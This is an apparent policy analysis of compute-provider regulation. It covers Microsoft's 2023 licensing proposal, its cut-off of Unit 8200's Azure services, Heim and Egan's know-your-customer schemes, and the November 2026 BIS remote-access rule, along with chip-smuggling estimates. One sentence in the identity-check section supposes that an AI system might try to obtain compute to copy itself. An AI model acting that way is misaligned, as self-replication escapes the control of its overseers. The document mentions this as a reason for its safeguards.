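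Tan gives two more reasons for letting Chinese companies rent computing power. First, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers, so a Chinese developer that rents from these providers may reveal its progress. Second, the American government can threaten to cut these customers off. It can carry out that threat only once, so it may gain more by saving it for a crisis.

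The intelligence argument has a serious weakness. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centers in third countries because they know American agencies can collect information more easily in the United States. If so, the agencies are least likely to see the developers with the most to hide. The argument also conflicts with the trade associations' warning that foreign customers will leave if they suspect American cloud providers of passing their data to the government.

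Cutting off computing access later can stop a customer from training its next model, but not from using one it has already trained and copied elsewhere. Both of Tan's reasons concern what the government gains by waiting, so officials could accept them and still want to make the eventual decision themselves.

### Microsoft's proposal of 2023

Microsoft had asked for much stricter rules a year before the industry's comments. Its May 2023 policy paper, *Governing AI*, proposed that a new regulator license the developers of the most capable models and the data centers that test or deploy them. Data center operators would apply the know-your-customer principle used in banking, at least for sensitive uses, and might report large training runs to the regulator. Microsoft praised American developers' safety standards but argued that society should not rely on "good judgment and self-restraint alone".

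In its April 2024 comment, Microsoft asked Commerce to drop what it called "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements", according to *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024). The comment did not simply reverse Microsoft's position, because the 2023 plan concerned a small class of very capable models, while the Commerce proposal covered every foreign customer, however small. A skeptic might add that Microsoft can afford a license more easily than its smaller rivals can, although the company wrote that developers could qualify with their own data centers. Whatever its motive, Microsoft, one of the largest providers, had said publicly that provider discretion was not enough for the most powerful systems.

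### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft later had to use that discretion in a hard case involving Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, which began storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2022. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call revealed the arrangement on 6 August 2025. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites the Guardian's figure of 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, though some of it may not have belonged to the unit.

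Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September it announced that it had disabled some of the storage and AI services the unit used. That was 50 days after the press reports and about three years after the storage began.

Microsoft knew who its customer was and could see how much storage the ministry used, where, and which AI services it had bought, but it did not look at what the ministry had stored. Smith (2025), Microsoft's president, explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to staff, that the reviewers had used only the company's own records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails. He thanked the Guardian, whose outside sources had information that Microsoft "could not access" because of its privacy commitments to customers.

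Some employees may have known more than headquarters did. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Media response* records that Microsoft told the Guardian it had "no information" about what kind of data the military planned to store. Yet TRT World's *Microsoft disables Israeli defence ministry's use of its cloud, AI services* says the investigation found that Microsoft staff had helped build a separate, specially secured area of Azure for the unit, and that some described working with military contractors daily. Microsoft later investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief* (2026) reports that the subsidiary's head left in 2026.

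Microsoft acted only after journalists supplied specific allegations, because its ordinary checks had not found the problem. A review it described in May 2025 had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Employees and activists had protested for months, and Microsoft had fired two of the protesters.

Even so, the case strongly supports provider discretion in one respect, because Microsoft stopped a use that governments would probably have allowed. Berger argues that executive agencies can't reliably second-guess measures taken in the name of national security, and that courts tend to defer to them. The customer was also the army of a close American ally, so an access rule written in Washington would probably have given it access. People who worry about how governments use computing power have reason to want providers to keep the right to refuse.

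The case weakens the claim that providers know their customers and can act within hours. Microsoft could switch off a service quickly once it decided to, but it took years to learn that it should. By then the cut-off may have achieved little. Israeli military officials told local media that the unit had backed up its data and lost no operational capability. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that, according to the Guardian's sources, the unit planned to move the data to Amazon. The digital-rights group EFF had raised similar concerns with Google and Amazon the year before, and neither answered substantively. A customer that one provider refuses can therefore look for another with looser standards.

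Berger also asks whether a private company should have this much power over a state's security services. Microsoft could have been wrong, and its customer had no independent body to appeal to. He suggests that American lawmakers consider whether the government should have a say in such decisions, but warns that it might restrict companies too hastily.

Basic identity checks would not have helped, because the unit had not hidden who it was, but a duty to ask about purpose might have. If Microsoft had required the unit to declare what it would store before building it a separate system, headquarters would have had to consider that use years earlier. The unit could have lied, but employees working on the project might then have noticed that the stored data didn't match the declaration. Microsoft has since moved in this direction. After an outside law firm finished the review in 2026, the company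 announced stricter checks before it signs contracts with security agencies and an anonymous channel for staff to report concerns, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026).

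## The case for rules set by regulators and enforced by providers

Microsoft wrote its new checks itself and can change them at any time. People who want regulators to make the rules would still have Microsoft check customers and cut them off, but a public authority would decide whom it must check and refuse. Researchers published detailed schemes of this kind in 2023 and 2024. The US Commerce Department proposed one but never put it into force. In November 2026, it began applying another to data centers abroad.

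### Four jobs for the provider

Heim and colleagues propose that regulators make rules for AI developers. Compute providers would help regulators see whether developers comply, and would act against those that don't.

The provider would have four jobs. First, it would guard its machines and the models its customers keep on them, which matters to a regulator because a thief who copies a model isn't bound by any promise its developer made. Second, it would record who used how much compute. A government can use these records to see how compute is spread across the country, and after an incident they can help investigators find out who was responsible. Third, the provider would verify what customers tell the authorities. If developers have to report training runs above a certain size, for example, the provider can compare a developer's report with its own records. Fourth, it would enforce the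 rules by limiting or refusing compute, such as when a developer wants to run a model without a license that the law requires.

Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the authorities as separate from record-keeping. A law could require providers to keep records but hand them over only in certain cases. That would partly satisfy the civil-liberties groups, whose main objection in 2024 was to how much data the government would collect.

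Heim and colleagues' account of the problem suggests why they wouldn't let providers choose the rules as well as enforce them, though they don't argue the point at length. Authorities mostly have to rely on what AI companies report about themselves, and those companies have growing reasons to obscure that information. Many providers are themselves AI companies, or are those companies' investors and closest partners, so if providers chose the rules, one interested party would be supervising another.

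Voluntary promises have a similar weakness, according to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). Seven leading American AI companies agreed to safety and security standards in 2023, but nobody could enforce the agreement, and Egan and Heim doubted that it would change how the rest of the industry behaved.

A government may also know things about a customer that a provider can't find out. For example, an intelligence agency might know that a trading firm in Singapore belongs to a Chinese weapons laboratory, when the provider knows only that the firm pays on time.

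Even if a regulator sets the rule, a provider can still profit from careless checks, because it collects rent from customers who should have failed them. But a written limit makes a breach easier to prove. An inspector has to compare a chip count and an ownership record with the limit, rather than show that the provider should have foreseen a disaster. In the earlier example of a $200 million margin, the provider had a 10 percent chance of paying the fine, so it would refuse the customer only if the fine exceeded $2 billion. If a clear rule raised that chance to 50 percent, any fine above $400 million would be enough.

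### An identity-check scheme, step by step

Egan and Heim based their scheme on the know-your-customer checks first developed in banking. A threshold would limit it to customers with enough compute to build a frontier model. They would set this threshold in total operations, which providers can estimate from the chip-hours they bill. An H100 running at its peak of about 10^15 operations per second performs 3.6 × 10^18 in an hour. A customer would need about 28 million H100-hours to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, or about 69 million at 40 percent of peak. The provider knows the exact number of hours but has to estimate how close to peak speed the chips ran.

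The government would revise the threshold regularly, because developers keep finding ways to achieve the same capabilities with fewer operations. A customer could also stay below the threshold by splitting its work among several providers. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to cooperate with each other and with the government to catch evasion. They also ask the government to publish guidance on antitrust law, since providers might fear that sharing information about customers with competitors would break it.

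A customer above the threshold would have to prove its identity, and the provider would have to look for signs of fraud. Egan and Heim want the customer to be a legitimate legal entity, partly because an AI system might one day try to obtain compute to copy itself.

The provider would then monitor how much compute each customer uses. It already tracks this for billing, so Egan and Heim see no loss of privacy. Monitoring could catch a customer that signs up for a small project and later expands it, which a check at sign-up would miss.

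Reporting is narrower than monitoring, since the government would describe the kinds of customer it considers high-risk and providers would report only those that match. A large American developer with an ordinary record might never appear in a report, although Egan and Heim also hope the scheme will warn officials of sudden advances in AI.

In the scheme's last step, the government could order providers to deny access to particular customers. Egan and Heim suggest combining this with an export rule that bars providers from renting above-threshold compute to companies on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. A provider could still rent any amount of compute to a Chinese company that wasn't on the list, unless the government objected.

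The provider has little discretion in this scheme. It judges whether a passport or a company register looks genuine and whether a customer fits a profile, but it doesn't decide which customers are dangerous. Egan and Heim want the government to design the scheme with the providers, because officials in 2023 knew little about how clouds work. This would still give industry some influence, and a provider that helps to set the threshold will probably prefer one that few of its customers reach.

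The scheme would also miss anyone who does damage with little compute, including most hackers. It is better suited to developers who train dangerous models, and it could cover American developers as well as foreign ones.

### The Commerce proposal of January 2024

The identity checks that cloud companies opposed in 2024 would have covered far more customers than Egan and Heim wanted, but would have stopped fewer of them. The Commerce Department's proposal would have required American providers to find out which of their customers were foreign, and to collect and verify each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and contact details. Providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers do the same, and certify their compliance to Commerce every year. These requirements would have applied regardless of how much a customer rented.

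Commerce could have exempted a provider from the identity checks if it judged that the provider ran a good program for detecting abuse. This was a concession to the industry's view that monitoring accounts works better than checking identities.

The AI part required providers to tell Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce would define "large" later. Providers didn't have to stop the training. Separately, Commerce could have ordered providers to close or restrict accounts belonging to particular foreign persons, or to customers in countries that attackers often used.

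The proposal did not cover American developers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the record keeping to domestic customers developing frontier AI, because a reckless American developer can do as much harm as a foreign one.

As of spring 2026, Commerce had not made the proposal binding. The reports on AI training were based on President Biden's order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks were based on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so the revocation didn't remove their legal basis.

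BIS has since put customer checks into some of its export licenses. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) in January set conditions for selling certain AI chips to China, including a requirement that the buyer screen its own users to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can't easily order a data center in Malaysia to turn away a customer, but it can control the supply of American chips. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) therefore regulates access through the chips. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a license if they know the chips are going to a data center that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP (total processing performance).

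Those companies are the ones that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The list in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also includes Haiti and the Central African Republic, but the main target is China. A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by signing through a subsidiary in Singapore, because BIS looks at the ultimate parent.

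An operator can't stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's chips among sites that work together. BIS adds up the compute at "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they run as one. If two linked sites each gave a Chinese company access to 400 H100s, the combined 800 would require a license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves such customers from the rest.

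Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that it is less clear whether an operator must add different customers' use together. If two unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 500 H100s in the same building, neither crosses the threshold alone, but their combined use does.

The rule also covers chips that have already arrived. Suppose an operator buys chips for European customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold. BIS counts that change as a transfer that needs a license, even though the chips have not moved. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that whoever has the chips must get the license, including an operator that had no part in importing them. BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not subject to its rules, and WilmerHale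 questions whether BIS has the authority to change this without a new law.

Using a middleman doesn't help the Chinese company either. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, BIS counts compute that a data center rents to a non-Chinese company if that company uses it to train models for a Chinese company, or even if it only provides models to one. A data center may therefore have to ask its tenants about their own customers, but existing contracts often give it no right to do so. Read literally, this could affect a French AI company with a few Chinese clients among thousands, and the published accounts don't show how BIS would treat such a company.

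### What sellers have to ask

A license requirement that depends on what a seller knows gives the seller a reason to avoid finding out, as in Ganuza and Gómez's model of gatekeepers. BIS tries to remove that reason by defining knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable. It also requires a seller that wants to show it lacked knowledge to obtain details of the data center's own customer checks. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), these checks must cover who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer.

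If the data center refuses to answer, or can't, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a forbidden use. The seller must then resolve the doubt or get a license before shipping. In practice, a data center that keeps its customers secret can no longer buy Nvidia chips easily. The rule works well when a data center doesn't answer but less well when it lies, since a false answer may look complete.

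Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that when a chip sale needs no license, the seller must still tell the buyer that it would have to get one to rent the chips to covered companies above the threshold. An operator that received this notice will find it hard to claim later that it didn't know about the rule.

### Exemptions, five countries and existing customers

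The threshold does not apply to compute that a data center provides only for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses the next video on a social network, but the seller has to report the arrangement to BIS. WilmerHale notes that the definition excludes any system that generates new content and requires the tool to be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting.

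This exemption is the only part of the rule that depends on what the compute is used for, and it will be hard to police because the same chips can rank videos in the afternoon and train a language model at night. It may also cover a lot of compute. DayOne runs the two largest data centers in Johor, the Malaysian state with most of the known overseas compute linked to Chinese tenants. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, DayOne gets 69 percent of its revenue from one company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. The export-control specialist Chris McGuire, quoted by ChinaTalk, warned that a broad reading of the exemption would create a huge loophole.

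A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. BIS considers chips sent to these countries more likely to reach forbidden buyers than chips sent elsewhere, and Commerce can add more countries. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports each month. Each report must include the parties and their parents, the number of chips and their TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

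The exemption helps American cloud companies compete. A Malaysian provider needs a license for chips that an American rival in Malaysia can import without one by filing a monthly report. But the exemption doesn't cover the rule on remote access, so the American company also needs a license to serve a large Chinese customer from Malaysia.

Data centers that were already serving such customers had 90 days from 19 November to get a license. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and stresses that applying by then is not enough; operators must have the license. An operator that applies promptly could therefore still miss the deadline if BIS is slow. BIS says the duty applies to those providing a "significant volume" of compute. It doesn't define the phrase here, but presumably means more than 12 million TPP. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge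 over China in AI* reports that operators who neither get a license nor drop their Chinese customers face fines, criminal charges or a place on the trade blacklist.

### How much compute 12 million TPP is

National Law Review estimates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would exceed the threshold of 758 H100s. Nvidia sells B200s in racks of 72, so five racks would be enough.

The training formula shows what such a cluster can do. At a peak of about 10^15 operations per second each and 40 percent of peak in use, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. They would need roughly ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the 2023 reporting threshold. Larger clusters get there much sooner:

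| Cluster | Multiple of the threshold | Time to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s or 334 B200s | 1 | About 10 years |
| INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwell chips in Indonesia | 7 | About 1.5 years |
| 15,000 B200s | 45 | About 12 weeks |

The INF Tech figure assumes that its chips perform like B200s. Tencent's contract for 15,000 chips in Japan would match the last row if all the chips were B200s.

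These times would roughly halve if the developer used 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, because the chips can then do about twice as many operations per second. The TPP would stay the same, since the formula multiplies the speed by the length of the numbers in bits.

A threshold of 758 H100s is lower than it needs to be just to stop companies from training leading models, since nobody could train one from scratch in a reasonable time with so few chips. But BIS also wants to limit the running of advanced models, which takes many chips when a model has millions of users, and ChinaTalk judges the threshold low enough to catch services that large. A low threshold also makes splitting an order less useful. A company that rented 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centers would have 7,500 without needing a license, but it would have trouble making them work together on one model. If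 the threshold were 10,000 H100s, a company could split its order the same way and get ten clusters that were each quite powerful.

BIS's threshold ignores time, so it can miss a small cluster that a customer rents for years. Egan and Heim proposed a threshold in total operations, which would count the computing done over those years. But a seller can count chips before shipping them, while total operations depend on how the buyer uses them afterward. BIS's measure is therefore probably better for an export rule, and total operations for a cloud company that can monitor its customers' use from month to month.

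### Who decides what

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the November 2026 rule but didn't draft it alone. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign that officials disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

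| | Decides | Has to do |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | Whether to grant each license | Review applications case by case |
| Chip or server seller | Whether a data center's answers are good enough to ship without a license | Obtain the data center's customer checks and warn it about later changes of use |
| Data center operator | Which covered companies to serve below the threshold | Find out who owns its customers, count the compute they can use, and get a license before exceeding the threshold |

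This is close to the division of labor that Heim and colleagues recommended, except that hardware sellers now enforce the rules alongside providers. Including sellers makes sense abroad. The operator of a small data center in Johor may not fear an American agency, but it needs chips, and Nvidia and its server builders have reason to fear BIS.

However, the written rule determines who needs a license but leaves open the most important choice, which is who should get one. ChinaTalk notes that BIS gives no factors for making that decision. BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year, so it could examine each closely. But an operator can't tell in advance whether a Chinese university's medical project has a better chance than a Chinese developer's next language model.

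One earlier case suggests that many applicants may get no answer. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million of Nvidia's H200 chips for their own data centers in Southeast Asia, and ChinaTalk reports that BIS returned all the applications without acting on them. Those were requests to buy a huge number of chips, so BIS may treat someone who wants to rent a thousand differently. But if it handles both the same way, the license requirement will work as a ban above the threshold.

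Sellers may also apply a stricter rule than the one BIS wrote. The BIS rule lets a data center give Chinese firms up to 12 million TPP without a license. Haider's *Neoclouds Told To Choose* cites a CNBC report that Nvidia's chip sellers now refuse to supply neoclouds that rent any capacity to those firms. Before the rule came out, according to the same report, Nvidia refused only customers that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese firms.

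Hamdani's argument about third parties explains why sellers would refuse sales that the rules allow. If a neocloud rents 200 H100s to a Chinese start-up, the start-up gets most of the benefit, while the seller has to check the neocloud's customers and risks a penalty if the number of chips grows. With other buyers waiting for the same chips, the seller loses little by refusing. This leads to undergranting and returns part of the decision to private companies. BIS could reduce undergranting by giving sellers a clear way to show that a data center is below the threshold, such as a standard form that protects them from penalties for a limited period.

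The rule doesn't cover data centers in the United States because, as National Law Review explains, it applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries. A Chinese company that can't rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia without a license could therefore try to rent them in Virginia, where the 2024 proposal would have required the provider to identify the company and report large training runs. American law is thus in some ways stricter about American chips abroad than about the same chips at home, a gap ChinaTalk expects BIS to address.

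### What has changed since 19 November

The rule took effect before the public could comment on it, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027. The wording had apparently not changed by early December, when Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney described the same terms that BIS had published.

Companies have moved faster than officials. Besides the reported refusals to supply neoclouds, chip sellers are looking for new buyers for chips they had set aside for data centers with Chinese tenants, Haider writes. Before the rule existed, Oracle canceled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November after American officials expressed concern, according to ChinaTalk. Oracle made that decision under government pressure, and Tencent had no published rule to read or contest.

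The main test of enforcement will be in Malaysia, where Mint expects American officials to examine who owns and uses Nvidia chips before the February deadline. The United States is also sending export-control officers to its embassies to look for smuggling. Malaysia's trade minister has announced that data centers there will have to disclose how many AI chips they import and how much power they use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those figures could help BIS notice a data center that draws far more power than its declared customers use.

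### Europe, Britain and China

Other large jurisdictions put less of this work on compute providers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and it requires the model's developer, but not the company that rented out the chips, to notify the European Commission. A cluster of 758 H100s could reach that threshold in about a year, so a developer could fall under the EU's rules for the most powerful models while using barely enough compute to concern BIS.

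European cloud companies must by law protect personal data and secure their systems, but these duties don't require them to ask what a customer wants AI chips for. The UK also seems to have no rule that makes providers check large AI customers. China's Cybersecurity Law comes closer because it requires companies to verify users' real names for many online services, but that duty doesn't depend on how much compute a user rents or require the provider to report a large training run.

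## Broad chip denial compared with context-sensitive compute rules

Under the November 2026 rule, a data center can rent Chinese companies up to 12 million TPP without a license and can ask permission to rent them more. Supporters of broad denial would allow neither, whatever the customer's purpose. Supporters of context-sensitive rules think access should depend on who the customer is, how much compute it wants and what it plans to use the compute for.

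### The case for refusing everyone

Members of Congress have made the case most bluntly. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule by saying that America's most advanced AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Mike Lawler sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate cloud rentals as exports. He calls those rentals the "weakest link" in American export controls, Tan reports. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

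Lawler's bill would let BIS restrict rentals without requiring it to ban them, and Moolenaar was praising a rule with a threshold and an exemption, so neither man was asking for broad denial in its pure form. But if their arguments are right, it is hard to see why any Chinese customer should get access.

The first argument for controlling rentals as well as sales is consistency. A chip does the same calculations for a company in Shanghai whether it sits in Shanghai or in Malaysia, so it makes little sense to forbid the sale and allow the rental. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, supports the bill of that name for this reason. National Law Review reports that after the United States tightened its controls on sales, demand for the best chips plummeted in China and rose in nearby countries, until Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly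 ranked among the top ten importers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called its new control on rentals a "logical extension of existing controls".

A government could treat chip sales and rentals consistently by allowing both, so consistency alone doesn't favor denial. In the same month that the House voted, American officials reopened a way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the two developments as mixed signals. A Chinese company that can get a license to buy an H200 could reasonably object to being barred from renting one.

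Supporters of denial also doubt that anyone can reliably find out what a customer does with its chips. Heim and Egan (2023), who oppose a blanket ban, concede part of this. Their comment to BIS, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, acknowledged that a provider can ask customers about their plans but will have difficulty verifying the answers. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which is designed to make it technically impossible for them to see what the customer is running.

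A third argument would apply even if every customer told the truth. Compute is interchangeable, so renting chips for a harmless purpose can free other chips for a harmful one. Suppose a company owns 10,000 chips in China and uses 6,000 to run a shopping service and 4,000 to train a language model. It then rents 6,000 similar chips in Malaysia and moves the shopping service there. An inspector in Malaysia would find only the shopping service, but the company could now train its model on all 10,000 chips in China. If this happens often, rules about the purpose of a rental achieve very little, and only the total amount of compute matters.

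Finally, a simple rule like broad denial should be easier to enforce, because officials wouldn't have to judge a customer's plans or count its chips. Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, showing that BIS is already stretched by its work on physical chips.

Broad denial would still require finding out whether a customer is Chinese, which may be the hardest part. A company can rent through a shell company, hide its location with a virtual private network or spread its work across several data centers. Tan points out that a government could avoid this problem by barring all foreign customers, but it would lose much revenue and anger its allies. Broad denial therefore needs much the same identity checks as a context-sensitive rule, and mainly saves the work that comes after those checks.

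Supporters also argue on commercial grounds that renting American chips lets Chinese developers catch up with American developers sooner and perhaps at lower cost. Some also want more bargaining power for Washington. Tan explains that if Chinese companies couldn't rent chips, a license to buy them would be worth more to Beijing, and Washington could ask for more in return. This argument is hard to reconcile with Moolenaar's position, because Washington can't bargain over chip sales if it will never allow them.

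### Why a rental differs from a sale

Heim and Egan, who also designed the identity-check scheme described earlier, reject the premise that a sale and a rental are the same thing. They compare the control that a government has over each:

| | Chips sold abroad | Compute rented out |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Controls the first destination, but not where the chips go next | Provider can refuse whole countries, if it checks its customers well enough |
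| End user | Knows the first buyer, but not later ones | Provider can keep checking who the customer is |
| End use | No control after the sale | Provider sees how much compute the customer uses, which suggests how large and risky the project is |
| Changing one's mind | Impossible after export | Provider can limit or stop access at any time |

The last row matters most to the argument. A government that sells 10,000 chips to a company can't get them back if it later learns that the company works for the Chinese military. A provider that rented out the chips can end the rental that day, though the customer keeps whatever it has already trained. Mistakes therefore do less damage with rentals, which is a reason to allow some rentals to customers who shouldn't be able to buy.

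For this reason Heim and Egan advised BIS against a blanket ban in December 2023. They expected that a ban would make American cloud companies lose market share, move customers to countries with fewer rules and give China more reason to develop its own technology. They instead recommended their identity-check scheme, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. If large AI models turned out to be dangerous, the government could quickly extend the scheme's limits on blacklisted companies to other Chinese customers.

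Heim and Egan also had a partial answer to the problem of interchangeable compute. Every six months, cloud companies would tell the Commerce Department how much compute customers in each region were renting. A jump in small Chinese rentals might mean that companies were moving routine work abroad to free their own chips for training, or that one company was splitting a large job among several providers. To catch splitting, they suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two providers find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists.

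This would have alerted the government to the problem without limiting it. A cap on the total computing power that Chinese companies could rent would be a stronger safeguard, and officials could base it on the same reports.

Heim and Egan's advice depended on conditions that have since changed. They wrote that the models of 2023 had not yet proved dangerous enough to justify strong restrictions, but models have become much more capable since then. They also expected American officials to see new dangers first, because President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report the results of safety tests. That order is no longer in force, and the proposed customer checks never took effect. The United States thus left rentals open for three years without the monitoring that, according to Heim and Egan, made this safe.

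The comparison is also most accurate for American cloud companies. When a Malaysian company buys Nvidia chips and rents them to a Chinese customer, the arrangement includes both a sale and a rental. The Malaysian company can stop the rental, but the American government can't do so directly, and nobody can recall the chips if the company sends them to China.

A cloud company that was supposed to control access to its chips may already have smuggled some to China. Megaspeed, based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nobody has proved that the missing chips went to China.

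### What the chip controls have let through

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China through the end of 2025. That would be about a third of all the compute in China and 3 percent of the world's. Epoch AI is 90 percent confident that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

The researchers estimated the total in two ways. For the first, they added up the chips that indictments and press investigations alleged had gone missing outside China, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this figure to account for allegations that might be false or exaggerated and chips that might never have reached China, then raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling. Their median estimate was 530,000.

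They also made an estimate from the black market inside China. They multiplied the estimated number of dealers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). After adding an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers, they got a median of 700,000 chips. For both estimates, they drew the uncertain numbers at random many times to produce a range of possible totals. They then averaged the two sets of results, giving more weight to the one based on missing chips, to get the final estimate.

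The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI's central assumption is that investigators have found a quarter of it, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent, which would make the true total between 10 and 1.25 times the known amount. Two cases, Megaspeed and a group of employees at the server builder Supermicro, also account for about nine-tenths of the allegations about missing chips. American prosecutors allege that the Supermicro employees diverted $2.5 billion of hardware, but they explicitly describe only $510 million of it as having reached China.

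Two earlier estimates were lower. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria in ChinaTalk, built on that work and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total. The estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since Epoch AI also borrowed parts of the think tank's method.

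Zakaria estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. They bought about 460,000 legally from foreign suppliers, got about 900,000 from Chinese manufacturers and rent roughly a million abroad, with smuggled chips making up the rest. In a companion article with the same title, ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino started from the work that Chinese AI systems do and also reached 2.8 million. The agreement offers limited reassurance because Corvino assumed that 20 percent of all the chips are working at any moment, and with 10 or 30 percent his estimate would have been 5.6 million or 1.9 million.

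The world has about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute, so Chinese companies have access to about an eighth or a seventh of it. Five American companies own over 70 percent, or at least 14 million H100-equivalents. That is about five times as much as Chinese companies can use and nearly eight times as much as there is in China.

The controls probably explain some of this gap, though American companies have also spent more. Smuggled servers can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which suggests that the controls have some effect. *Silent Saboteurs*, a report from the consultancy Rhodium Group (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025), says that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has admitted that a shortage of chips holds it back. Yet four months after OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning model, DeepSeek released a comparable one at about 4 percent of the price. Having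 less compute has made progress harder for Chinese developers but has not kept them far behind.

A ban on rentals might also increase smuggling. As National Law Review remarks, a data center owner has little reason to smuggle chips into China if it can legally rent them to Chinese customers. In April 2025 the United States stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that over $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China illegally in the next three months. This doesn't prove that the H20 ban caused the smuggling, since the most popular smuggled chip was the far more powerful B200, which had recently become available.

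Suppose a ban ended the rental of 1,000 chips and smugglers replaced 300 of them. Chinese companies could use 700 fewer chips, but nobody outside China could monitor or switch off the 300 smuggled ones. An official who cares mostly about the total would accept that result, but one who values the power to intervene later might not.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which combined elements of both approaches. It required a license to export advanced AI chips almost anywhere, with exceptions that depended on the country, the company and the size of the order.

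The AI Diffusion Rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips freely. China and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy practically none, as before. Every other country, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, faced limits.

A buyer in this middle group had several ways to get chips:

| Route | Who could use it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small order | Most buyers | About 1,700 H100s, without a license |
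| Ordinary license | Anyone sending chips to the country | About 50,000 H100s for the whole country from 2025 to 2027 |
| National approval | Companies from outside the embargoed countries that met security requirements | Up to 320,000 H100s per company in each country by 2027 |
| Universal approval | Companies from the United States and its close allies | No more than 7 percent of the company's chips in any one country outside the allied group |

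The national limit comes from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), companies with universal approval also had to keep at least 75 percent of their chips in the United States and allied countries, and the American companies among them had to keep at least half in the United States.

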